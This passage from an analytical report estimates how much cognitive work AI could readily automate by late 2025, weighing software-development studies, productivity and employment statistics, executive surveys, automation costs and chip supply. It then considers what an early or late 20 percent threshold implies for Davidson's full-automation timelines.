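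Both figures exceed 20 percent. They overstate how much coding AI could automate, because the parts have to fit together and a person has to find the one part in five that fails. But they understate how much of the other work it could automate, because they leave out anything AI could do in testing, review or documentation. A capability share above 20 percent for software developers therefore seems likely by late 2025, at least for work with clear instructions.

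AI did much worse when instructions were less clear. Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code finishes tasks for Anthropic staff without corrections, as judged by another copy of Claude. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26 percent in late 2025.

### AI research inside AI companies

AI companies have published estimates of how much of their own research AI does, partly because automating this research could speed up later progress. All the estimates are self-reported and from 2026.

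Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

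Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of it was fully autonomous. The share that Claude led had been under 1 percent in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 percent for March.

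The February figure is better evidence about 2025 than the August one. Two months after the end of 2025, Claude led almost none of the research at one of the companies that used AI most, which suggests that people still had to guide nearly every task. AI could still have done more than 1 percent of the work, because Davidson would also count the parts it did under close direction.

Anthropic's code output allows a rough estimate of those parts. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa estimates the gain for researchers as

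gain = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding).

If half of working time is spent coding, producing eight times as much code gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. He says the increase in code was 2.5 times in the fourth quarter of 2025, for which the same formula gives a gain of about 1.6 times. AI would then have been saving 37 percent of the work.

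That estimate is probably too high, because AI tends to write more lines for the same result. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the increase by 1.8 lowers the gain for late 2025 to about 1.2 times, and the share of work saved to around 14 percent. It is therefore unclear whether AI had saved a fifth of researchers' work by then, even at Anthropic.

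Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate for March 2026. The median answer among the 130 polled was that AI let them produce four times as much. But METR, which reviewed the company's risk report, warns in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). It also reported 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday. This ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*).

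### Software's share of all pay

Automating all software development would not by itself bring the economy to 20 percent automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.65 million software developers in the United States in 2024, with average pay of around $145,000. They earned about $240 billion in total, or 2.4 percent of the roughly $10 trillion that all US workers earned.

This leaves out programming by people in other occupations, such as scientists and analysts. Daniotti and co-authors used task surveys and wages in about 900 occupations to estimate that the US spends $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year on labour for coding activities. The table assumes that AI does all the work in each row and, as before, that 70 percent of pay is for cognitive work. The last column shows what share of all other cognitive work AI would also have to do for the total to reach 20 percent.

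| Work that AI does completely | Share of all pay | Share of cognitive pay | Other cognitive work needed for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software developers do | 2.4% | 3.4% | 17% |
| All coding activities, low estimate | 6.4% | 9.1% | 12% |
| All coding activities, high estimate | 10.6% | 15.2% | 6% |

The high estimate would make software count for much more toward the threshold, but it may be inflated, since labour costs can include benefits as well as pay. AI was also far from doing all software work in 2025. If it could do 40 percent of what software developers do, that would add only about 1.4 percentage points to AI's share of cognitive pay. Whether AI reached the threshold early therefore depends mostly on what it could do in other office work, where far fewer researchers have measured its effect on output.

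## Traces in productivity and employment statistics

National statistics cover the whole economy, including the office work that studies of programmers leave out. If AI had been doing a fifth of US cognitive work by the end of 2025, output should have been at least 4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. From 2022 to 2025, US productivity grew only about 2.6 percent more than its earlier trend, and much of that extra growth probably had other causes.

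### What 20 percent should have added to output

Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, links savings on particular tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ (cost of the affected tasks ÷ total output) × share of that cost saved.

If a set of tasks accounts for 10 percent of output and AI halves their cost, the same labour and capital can produce about 5 percent more. This calculation works best for small changes in a competitive economy. Acemoglu used it for his forecast of at most 0.66 percent.

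Applying it to the United States requires converting pay into a share of output. Workers received 53 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The saving depends on how much checking people do. In the earlier contract example, AI did five hours of work and a lawyer spent two hours checking it, a saving of 60 percent. The last column assumes that checking and the AI together cost only a tenth as much as the original work.

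| Work AI does, as a share of all pay | Cost as a share of output | Gain if AI saves 60% | Gain if AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 14% (a fifth of cognitive pay, if 70% of pay is for cognitive work) | 7.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 9.5% |

These are total gains compared with an economy without AI, not gains per year. The figures are based on people working the same hours and using the saved time productively. If firms instead laid people off and kept output the same, output per hour would rise about twice as much.

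### Measured productivity growth

US output per hour grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, according to March 2026 figures reported by CME Group. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives 2.1 percent for 2025. Total growth over the three years was about 7.3 percent, compared with the 4.6 percent it would have been at the 2007–2019 average of 1.5 percent a year.

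If AI caused the whole 2.6 percent difference, and the need for people to check its work reduced its savings to 60 percent, AI was doing about 8 percent of all work by pay, or 12 percent of cognitive work. This estimate is generous, because productivity grew fastest in 2024, when workers reported that AI saved them only 1.4 percent of their hours. Growth has also averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, which implies that it was already close to 2 percent before ChatGPT.

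Nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. For AI to have added 4.5 percent, the lowest figure in the table for a realised share of 20 percent, growth from other sources would have had to slow to 0.9 percent a year, which is slow but possible. For AI to have added 9.5 percent, productivity would otherwise have had to fall by 0.7 percent a year, which is much harder to believe.

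Productivity growth did not pick up in 2026 either. In the third quarter, productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent but was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Over roughly the same period, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly quadrupled.

The statistics are too imprecise to detect a realised share of 2 percent. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. Largely as a result, its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Over six years, that revision raises the estimated level of productivity by about 1 percent, which is at least as much as the gain shown in the table for AI doing 2 percent of the work.

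### Why the effect could be smaller or later

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They call the slowest-improving tasks "weak links" because these limit output however well machines do the rest. In their main simulation, continued automation makes growth accelerate, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and only 19 percent higher by 2060. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. The simulation projects historical automation trends forward, so the 4 percent figure is not an estimate of how automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would affect output.

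Weak links can limit output without limiting productivity. Suppose a shirt factory has 20 workers who cut cloth and 80 who sew it, and AI takes over all the cutting. If the cutters learn to sew, output can rise by 25 percent. If they can't, output stays the same, because sewing is the weak link. But if the factory dismisses the cutters, it makes the same number of shirts with 80 workers instead of 100, so output per hour still rises by 25 percent. Productivity stays flat only if the factory keeps the cutters with nothing useful to do. In the wider economy, the gain would also shrink if the dismissed cutters moved to much less productive jobs.

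Jones and Tonetti's model also implies that productivity gains lag automation. Firms automate a task as soon as a machine costs no more than a worker, so they save nothing at first. The gains come later because machines improve faster than people. This probably applies to tasks where checking AI's work takes almost as long as doing the task. It applies less to AI use as a whole, since each dollar spent on AI in late 2025 seems to have saved several dollars of labour.

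Workers may also use the time they save to work less. If half of the saved time produced nothing, automating 20 percent of cognitive work would raise output by only 2.2 percent, which would fit within the growth above trend.

GDP leaves out most of the value people get from free chatbots, but this omission is too small to matter much here. US users valued generative AI at $112 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP.

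### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Denmark's monthly records of each person's pay and hours to surveys on AI use. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support specialists. They compared changes in pay and hours between people who took up chatbots and similar people who did not, and made the same comparison between workplaces.

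They found no effect on either. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent, as FlowingData (2025) reported. The revised version, which follows workers until December 2024, rules out effects larger than 2 percent. According to the abstract of an intermediate version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, this also holds for intensive users, early-career jobs and workplaces that had invested heavily in AI.

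Low adoption does not explain the result. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the revised paper, reports that 93 percent of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it, provided the tools and offered training. Even where employers did nothing, 41 percent used them.

The finding rules out large cuts in paid work among people and firms that adopted AI, but it is consistent with a large realised share. If AI takes over four hours of someone's 40-hour week and the person spends them on other duties, AI is doing a tenth of the original work while recorded hours and pay stay the same. This seems to be what usually happened, since 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Their answers also suggest that little of it became leisure, which weakens the case for slack. However, the records stop a year before the end of 2025, so they do not cover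 the first capable programming agents or anything after them.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest sign of an effect on jobs comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

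| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had matched growth in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap for older workers. Firms had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

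Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI to be the cause, and they tested several other explanations:

- *Interest rates.* Economists at Google blamed these, according to Fortune (2026). In a regression comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment fell 17.9 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates changed this only to 17.8 points.
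- *A slump in technology hiring.* The gap was about as large without computing occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms.
- *Remote work.* Adjusting for it left a gap of 15 to 17 points. Another team, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more.
- *Education.* Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Graduates' job prospects may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what people learn in college, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.
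- *The end of the pandemic boom.* Exposed occupations had grown faster than others until mid-2020 and then lost that lead. By November 2022 they were back at their earlier relative position, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP records. In a large government survey it fell only 2.2 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that falling early-career employment in exposed occupations did not come from the firms that had adopted AI. The Brookings Institution's review *Research on AI and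 the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap, it would account for at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the ADP sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. The share of pay would be smaller, because young workers earn less than average.

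### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) addressed the question most directly. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, the right time to assess AI's effects by 2025. Central banks helped recruit most of the respondents, and the surveyors did not pay them, which reduces the risk that impostors took part for the money.

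Across the four countries, an average of 69 percent of firms used AI. But more than 90 percent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected sales per employee. According to the company blog Development Corporate, the average productivity gain in the survey was 0.29 percent over the three years. By Hulten's formula, that would mean AI was doing about 1 percent of paid work.

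Executives can easily miss a gain of 1 percent when sales rise and fall for many other reasons, but they would be less likely to miss a large one. If the firms that reported no effect had none, the other 11 percent would need an average gain of about 40 percent to bring the overall average to 4.5 percent, unless those firms were much larger than the rest. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or 2.25 percent in the United States. Such low forecasts would be surprising if AI already did a fifth of their firms' cognitive work.

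### How large a share the statistics could hide

Suppose the firms reporting no effect had actually gained 1 percent, and the other 11 percent of firms had gained 10 percent. The average gain would be 2 percent. If people's checking reduced AI's savings to 60 percent, AI would have been doing about 6 percent of all work, or 9 percent of cognitive work. AI could therefore have been doing up to about 10 percent of cognitive work in late 2025 unnoticed.

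A share of 20 percent would be much harder to reconcile with the data. About half of the saved time would have had to produce nothing, and AI would have had to cause most of the above-trend growth since 2022. Workers would also have had to overlook most of the time they saved, since they reported saving only 2 percent of their hours.

Like revenue, these statistics do not measure the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, because AI adds to output only when people use it, and use can lag far behind capability. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920.

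## Whether low use means low capability

AI did only a few percent of cognitive work in late 2025, but Davidson's threshold depends on what AI could readily have done, meaning tasks where using it would be profitable, firms could integrate it within a year, and there were enough chips to run it. Low use is evidence against an early date for 20 percent automation only if firms would already have adopted AI wherever it met these three conditions. In 2025, many self-contained office tasks could probably have met the first two. The supply of chips was borderline, and AI was often too unreliable to take over longer pieces of work.

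### Whether automation would have paid

The figure of 23 percent that Acemoglu and Arnon used for profitable automation comes from Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They studied computer vision, AI that interprets images, and identified 414 tasks in US businesses that it might do. For each task and firm, they compared the cost of a custom system that matched workers' accuracy with the pay it would save over five years. A system is worth building if

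cost of building + maintenance, data and computing < workers × pay × share of their work that the task takes up,

with future costs and savings discounted at 5 percent a year.

In their example, a bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their work checking ingredients. A system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year. But in the model, engineering alone costs $1.765 million to build the system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. To cover those costs, the system would have to save about $630,000 a year, so the bakery would need to employ about 220 bakers.

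Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses. Those worth automating accounted for 0.4 percent, or 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks. Changing any single cost assumption raised that 23 percent share to 33 percent at most. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team call the expense of adapting a general model to each workplace the "last mile". Cheaper chips reduce this expense only slightly if engineers and data stay expensive.

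The result depends much more on how many firms share a system. With free data and computing and only a small engineering team, the share worth automating rose to 49 percent. If one system could serve the whole US economy, the share rose to 88 percent.

General-purpose language models are closer to the shared system, because the developer pays for training once and sells the same model to everyone. Svanberg and colleagues expected their reasoning to apply to language models too, but noted two differences. Language skills carry over between settings better than vision does, and firms often already have the text needed to adapt a model. They thought specialised knowledge would still require custom work. One manufacturer they studied wanted AI to identify its parts from customers' photos, which no general model could have learned from public data. They did not say what fraction of language tasks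 needs no such adaptation.

The table applies their three results to the two exposure estimates from earlier, again assuming that 70 percent of pay is for cognitive work.

| Share of exposed work worth automating | Share of cognitive pay, Acemoglu's exposure (20% of all pay) | Share of cognitive pay, Arnon's exposure (40% of all pay) |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (each firm builds its own system) | 7% | 13% |
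| 49% (minimal engineering) | 14% | 28% |
| 88% (one system for the whole economy) | 25% | 50% |

These figures show that 23 percent is a poor upper limit for language models, but they don't measure AI's capability share, because the profitability figures come from computer vision and the exposure figures from untested ratings. If half of Arnon's exposed work needed little customisation, profitability alone would not keep AI below 20 percent.

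The cost of running AI rarely limited its use. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 in human wages and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Paying people to prepare the work and check the result usually costs more than running the AI.

### How long integration took

A year is long enough to build many custom systems. The $1.765 million figure in the vision model comes from a case study of a six-month project. The software company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to meet its target of doubling pull requests per developer. Programmers can test AI's work automatically, so firms in other industries might need longer.

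Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had less lasting success with AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, work it called equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

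Klarna's difficulty was quality rather than speed. On Davidson's scale, only the routine questions the assistant answered well would still count as work AI could readily do, not those that needed a person. The first month's figure of two-thirds therefore probably overstated the share of the work AI could take over. Both cases suggest that a determined firm could put AI to work on suitable tasks in less than a year, though two companies are too few to show how long integration usually takes.

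### Whether there were enough chips

Davidson's threshold also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the tasks. The newsletter writer caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, puts the number of knowledge workers worldwide at roughly 1 billion, so a fifth of their work would occupy 200 million people full-time. Davidson's benchmark of $7 trillion to $10 trillion a year gives a similar number if each worker earns $50,000 (140 million to 200 million people), but a much larger one if each earns $15,000 (470 million to 670 million).

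Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts other chips to H100s by their peak speed in 8-bit operations. About 16 million were running by then if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two.

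How much work these chips could do depends on how many tokens, the word fragments that language models process, they produce. Epoch AI estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models, and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is about 40 million tokens a day per chip. At the same rate, 16 million chips would produce about 630 trillion a day, or 3.2 million for each of the 200 million workers.

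AI could therefore replace these workers if it needed no more than 3.2 million tokens to do one person's daily work. Epoch AI estimates the number needed in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million a day. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests watching whether future systems can do a day of human work with between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens.

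The last column of the table assumes that only 44 percent of the chips are available, which is the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to running models rather than to training and research.

| Tokens AI needs per human workday | Workers that all 16 million chips could replace | Workers that 44% of them could replace |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of thought) | 2.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
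| 800,000 (METR tasks, low) | 790 million | 350 million |
| 2.7 million (implied by Epoch AI's central estimate) | 230 million | 100 million |
| 8 million (METR tasks, high) | 79 million | 35 million |
| 20 million (heavy use by agents) | 32 million | 14 million |

The central row is about half what is needed if 44 percent of the chips are available, and slightly more than enough if all of them are. The uncertainty is much larger than this difference. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI could run 7 million "digital workers", but its 90 percent interval is 400,000 to about 300 million. Scaled to 16 million chips, the interval is 13 million to 10 billion.

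Two other methods give lower results. The *Compute as People* newsletter estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 16 million chips running all day could replace about 96 million workers. If AI instead needed as much computation as Davidson estimates a human brain uses, the same chips could replace only about 12 million. This second figure is probably too low for tasks that AI can already do, since GPT-5 needs far less computation than the brain estimate for many of them.

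Many chips were also used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements and posts to show on social media. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most about 58 million workers at the central rate, even if the companies had stopped all training.

A shortage of chips could therefore have kept the automatable share below 20 percent even if the capability share was higher. Davidson had warned that this might happen if AI became capable early. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace even a threefold shortage would last only about a year.

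### When automating part of a job is impractical

Davidson also suggests that firms may find it impractical to automate part of a job until AI can do nearly all of it. Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour, in six steps of ten minutes, and AI can do the second, fourth and sixth. If a person needs six minutes to hand over each step and check the result, AI saves 30 minutes but the handovers and checks take 18, for a net saving of 12. If AI can do all six steps, the person needs only one handover and check for the whole claim, so doubling the number of steps AI can do raises the net saving from 12 minutes to 54.

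If each handover took ten minutes, automating the three separate steps would save nothing, so they would fail Davidson's profit test even though AI could do each one well. Low use would then be a sign of a low capability share, but the share could rise quickly once AI learned the remaining steps.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, reach a different conclusion about partial automation. In this follow-up to the vision study, firms can choose how accurate to make the AI and leave the rest of the task to people. Because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, it is often cheapest to stop before AI can do the whole task. The share of a task's labour that AI replaces is

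(uncertainty without AI − uncertainty left by AI) ÷ (uncertainty without AI − uncertainty the employer accepts),

up to a maximum of 100 percent. Uncertainty here means how hard it is to tell which of the possible answers is right. If a task starts with 10 units, the employer accepts 1 and AI leaves 4, AI replaces 6/9, or 67 percent, of the labour.

In the model, 10.8 percent of pay for vision work is worth automating when each firm builds its own system, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. This is lower than the earlier 23 percent, though the new study uses a different cost model and counts only the visual part of each task. Sharing systems within narrow industry groups raises the total to 96.7 percent.

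Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. But if one system serves the whole economy, 99.6 percent of pay is worth automating, with full automation making up 95.8 percentage points of that. Widely shared language models may be closer to this case than to a system built for one firm.

Their formula also leaves out the time people spend handing over and checking work, which is what matters in the insurance example, so it doesn't directly test Davidson's concern. Survey answers are more relevant, since workers reported saving time by using AI for small parts of their jobs. Partial automation was evidently practical for some work in 2025, but the small savings suggest that handovers and checking may have taken up much of the time AI saved.

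### Slow diffusion or missing capabilities

Use may be low because capable technologies take a long time to spread. When factories adopted electricity, many at first used a large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. Much larger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the building. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will also take decades to spread, because people, organisations and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

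This argument only partly supports an early date for 20 percent, because of Davidson's one-year limit. A task doesn't count if a firm would first have to spend five years reorganising, as a factory owner might have had to for electricity, or if a hospital would need years of trials before it could safely rely on AI. So some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a reason to lower the estimate of the capability share.

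The other explanation is that AI lacked abilities that most jobs require. When the Epoch AI researcher tried to have an agent publish an article, the agent at one point held the cursor over the button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than 10,000 subscribers. An agent that usually works but occasionally comes this close to a mistake needs someone watching it, which removes much of the saving.

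AI was particularly weak at using ordinary software. The researcher cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading and clicking on a screen. At that ratio, a model that can complete five-hour programming tasks half the time would have the same success rate on screen tasks of only three to eight minutes. This matters because many office tasks involve moving information between programs. A firm can sometimes avoid the problem by connecting the programs directly, and if it could do so profitably within a year, the task would still count.

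AI also lacked context and memory. A new employee gradually learns which customers are difficult and what the manager dislikes, but a model had only the information in its training data and the materials it was given. Firms could store notes and documents for it, but somebody had to write down what experienced staff knew.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| Observation | If diffusion is slow | If capabilities are missing |
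|---|---|---|
| A firm keeps using a 2025 model for several years | The model takes over more and more of the work | Its share of the work soon stops growing |
| A new firm organises its work around a 2025 model from the start | It needs far fewer people than its competitors | It still needs people for most of the same tasks |
| A firm makes automation a priority for a year | Most projects succeed and last | Errors force many firms to bring people back |
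| A better model comes out | Experienced users change their habits slowly | Experienced users quickly hand over more work |

The most informative test would track use of a single model over time, because growth in use could otherwise come from better AI. Few firms have a reason to run this test, since they can switch to a newer model.

OpenAI's staff provide some evidence, because they had easy access to the technology and knew it well. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average employee used less than 10 percent of their tokens on its Codex agent through August 2025. By the time of the paper, in 2026, Codex was the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting. OpenAI says adoption grew "in tandem with Codex's capabilities", which suggests that limited abilities had held back use at least until August 2025. But OpenAI sells Codex, and the share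 of tokens doesn't measure how much of the staff's work Codex does.

Other evidence points to slow diffusion. In Bick and colleagues' survey, which task people were doing explained little of the variation in whether they used AI for it. The task would probably matter more if AI's missing abilities were the main obstacle. Some workers could therefore probably have used the AI of 2025 in ways their coworkers already did. That would have raised the realised share, though not necessarily to 20 percent, because AI users saved only about 5 percent of their hours on average.

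## What an early or late placement implies for full-automation dates

If AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by the end of 2025, full automation would come in spring 2029, given recent rates of progress and Davidson's best guess for how much more computation it would need. But this date assumes that if 20 percent automation took less computation than Davidson estimated, full automation will too. If full automation still needs as much computation as Davidson estimated, the same rates put it around the end of 2031, whether AI reached 20 percent in 2025 or in 2028.

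### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

The number of years from 20 to 100 percent automation equals the effective FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude gained per year. The *Takeoff speeds report* first applies this rule with growth rates from an earlier AI forecast by Ajeya Cotra. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run, computation per dollar and the quality of algorithms each double about every two and a half years. Each therefore adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.36 in total, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 11 years to cross.

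Recent progress has been much faster. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made each operation about three times as effective every year. Together that is a 15-fold increase a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The table shows when AI would reach 100 percent at both rates, for Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude and for the one and eight that he said wouldn't surprise him.

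| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Years needed | 20% at the end of 2025 | 20% at the end of 2028 | 20% at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 11 | 2037 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 22 | 2048 | 2051 | 2054 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 |

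For a four-order gap, the choice of growth rate moves the end date by eight years, more than the six years between the earliest and latest starting points. One combination has already turned out to be wrong, because a one-order gap, recent growth and a start at the end of 2025 would have brought AI to 100 percent by about November 2026.

Growth of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year may not last. Part of it comes from using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run, and that share has a ceiling. Davidson estimated in 2022 that the share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that only a 10- to 100-fold increase would be left by 2030. Once the share reaches its ceiling, the largest run can grow only as fast as the stock of chips.

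If training computation grew only threefold a year, as the stock of AI chips did in 2025, and algorithms kept up their pace of improvement, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 4.2 years to close. Davidson expected slower growth in chips even after investors had recognised AI's potential, with spending and computation per dollar each doubling about every three years. At that pace the gap would take nearly six years to close, and a start at the end of 2025 would put full automation in late 2031.

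### How much effective compute the largest models had in 2025

Davidson's estimates are in 2020-FLOP, so the training computation of 2025 models must be converted to compare them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5e25 FLOP and algorithmic progress at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If training computation grew fivefold during the year, the largest run at the end of 2025 used about 2.5e26 FLOP. Six years of algorithmic progress at that rate, counted from the start of 2020, multiply this by about 250, which gives 6e28 2020-FLOP.

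The multiplier for algorithms is the least certain part. The result is about 2e29 if algorithms improved threefold every year, and about 1e27 if they improved only twofold every two and a half years, which Davidson called a conservative assumption.

By the central estimate, the largest models of 2025 had passed Davidson's lower limits of 1e27 and 1e28 for the 20 percent point, and a limit of 3e28 that he extrapolated from AI's market value. His argument from computation therefore no longer rules out 20 percent automation by the end of 2025.

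But this doesn't show that AI had reached 20 percent. His best guess for the 20 percent point was 1e32, about 1,600 times the central estimate for the largest training run at the end of 2025. If the largest run grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would reach 1e32 in the second half of 2028.

### Fixed gap or fixed requirement

Suppose new evidence showed that AI had reached 20 percent automation at the end of 2025, with 6e28 2020-FLOP. Davidson's estimate for 20 percent automation, 1e32, would then be too high by a factor of 1,600. His estimate for full automation, 1e36, might be too high by the same factor, or it might still be right. The table shows both cases, assuming growth of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

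| 20% reached at the end of | Largest run then (2020-FLOP) | Full automation if the gap is 4 orders | Requirement this implies | Full automation if the requirement is 1e36 | Gap this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6e28 | Spring 2029 | 6e32 | End of 2031 | 7.2 orders |
| 2028 | 2.5e32 | Spring 2032 | 2.5e36 | End of 2031 | 3.6 orders |
| 2031 | 1e36 | Spring 2035 | 1e40 | End of 2031 | None |

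If the gap between 20 percent and full automation is fixed, reaching 20 percent a year earlier also brings full automation forward by a year. If the requirement for full automation is fixed instead, an early start only lengthens the interval. The full-automation date then depends on growth alone, and at 0.36 orders of magnitude a year it would be the end of 2045 for any of the three starting points.

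The bottom row also shows that some beliefs conflict. If AI reached 20 percent only at the end of 2031, and full automation needed 1e36, AI would go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them at once. Someone who expects fast growth and a late 20 percent should therefore expect full automation to need more than 1e36.

Which assumption is better depends on why AI reached 20 percent early. Language models may be unusually good at certain tasks. Davidson lists task features that favour AI, such as plentiful training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes that do little harm. Much writing and programming has these features. If AI reached 20 percent mainly through such work, the remaining tasks are no closer to being automated than before, and the requirement should stay the same.

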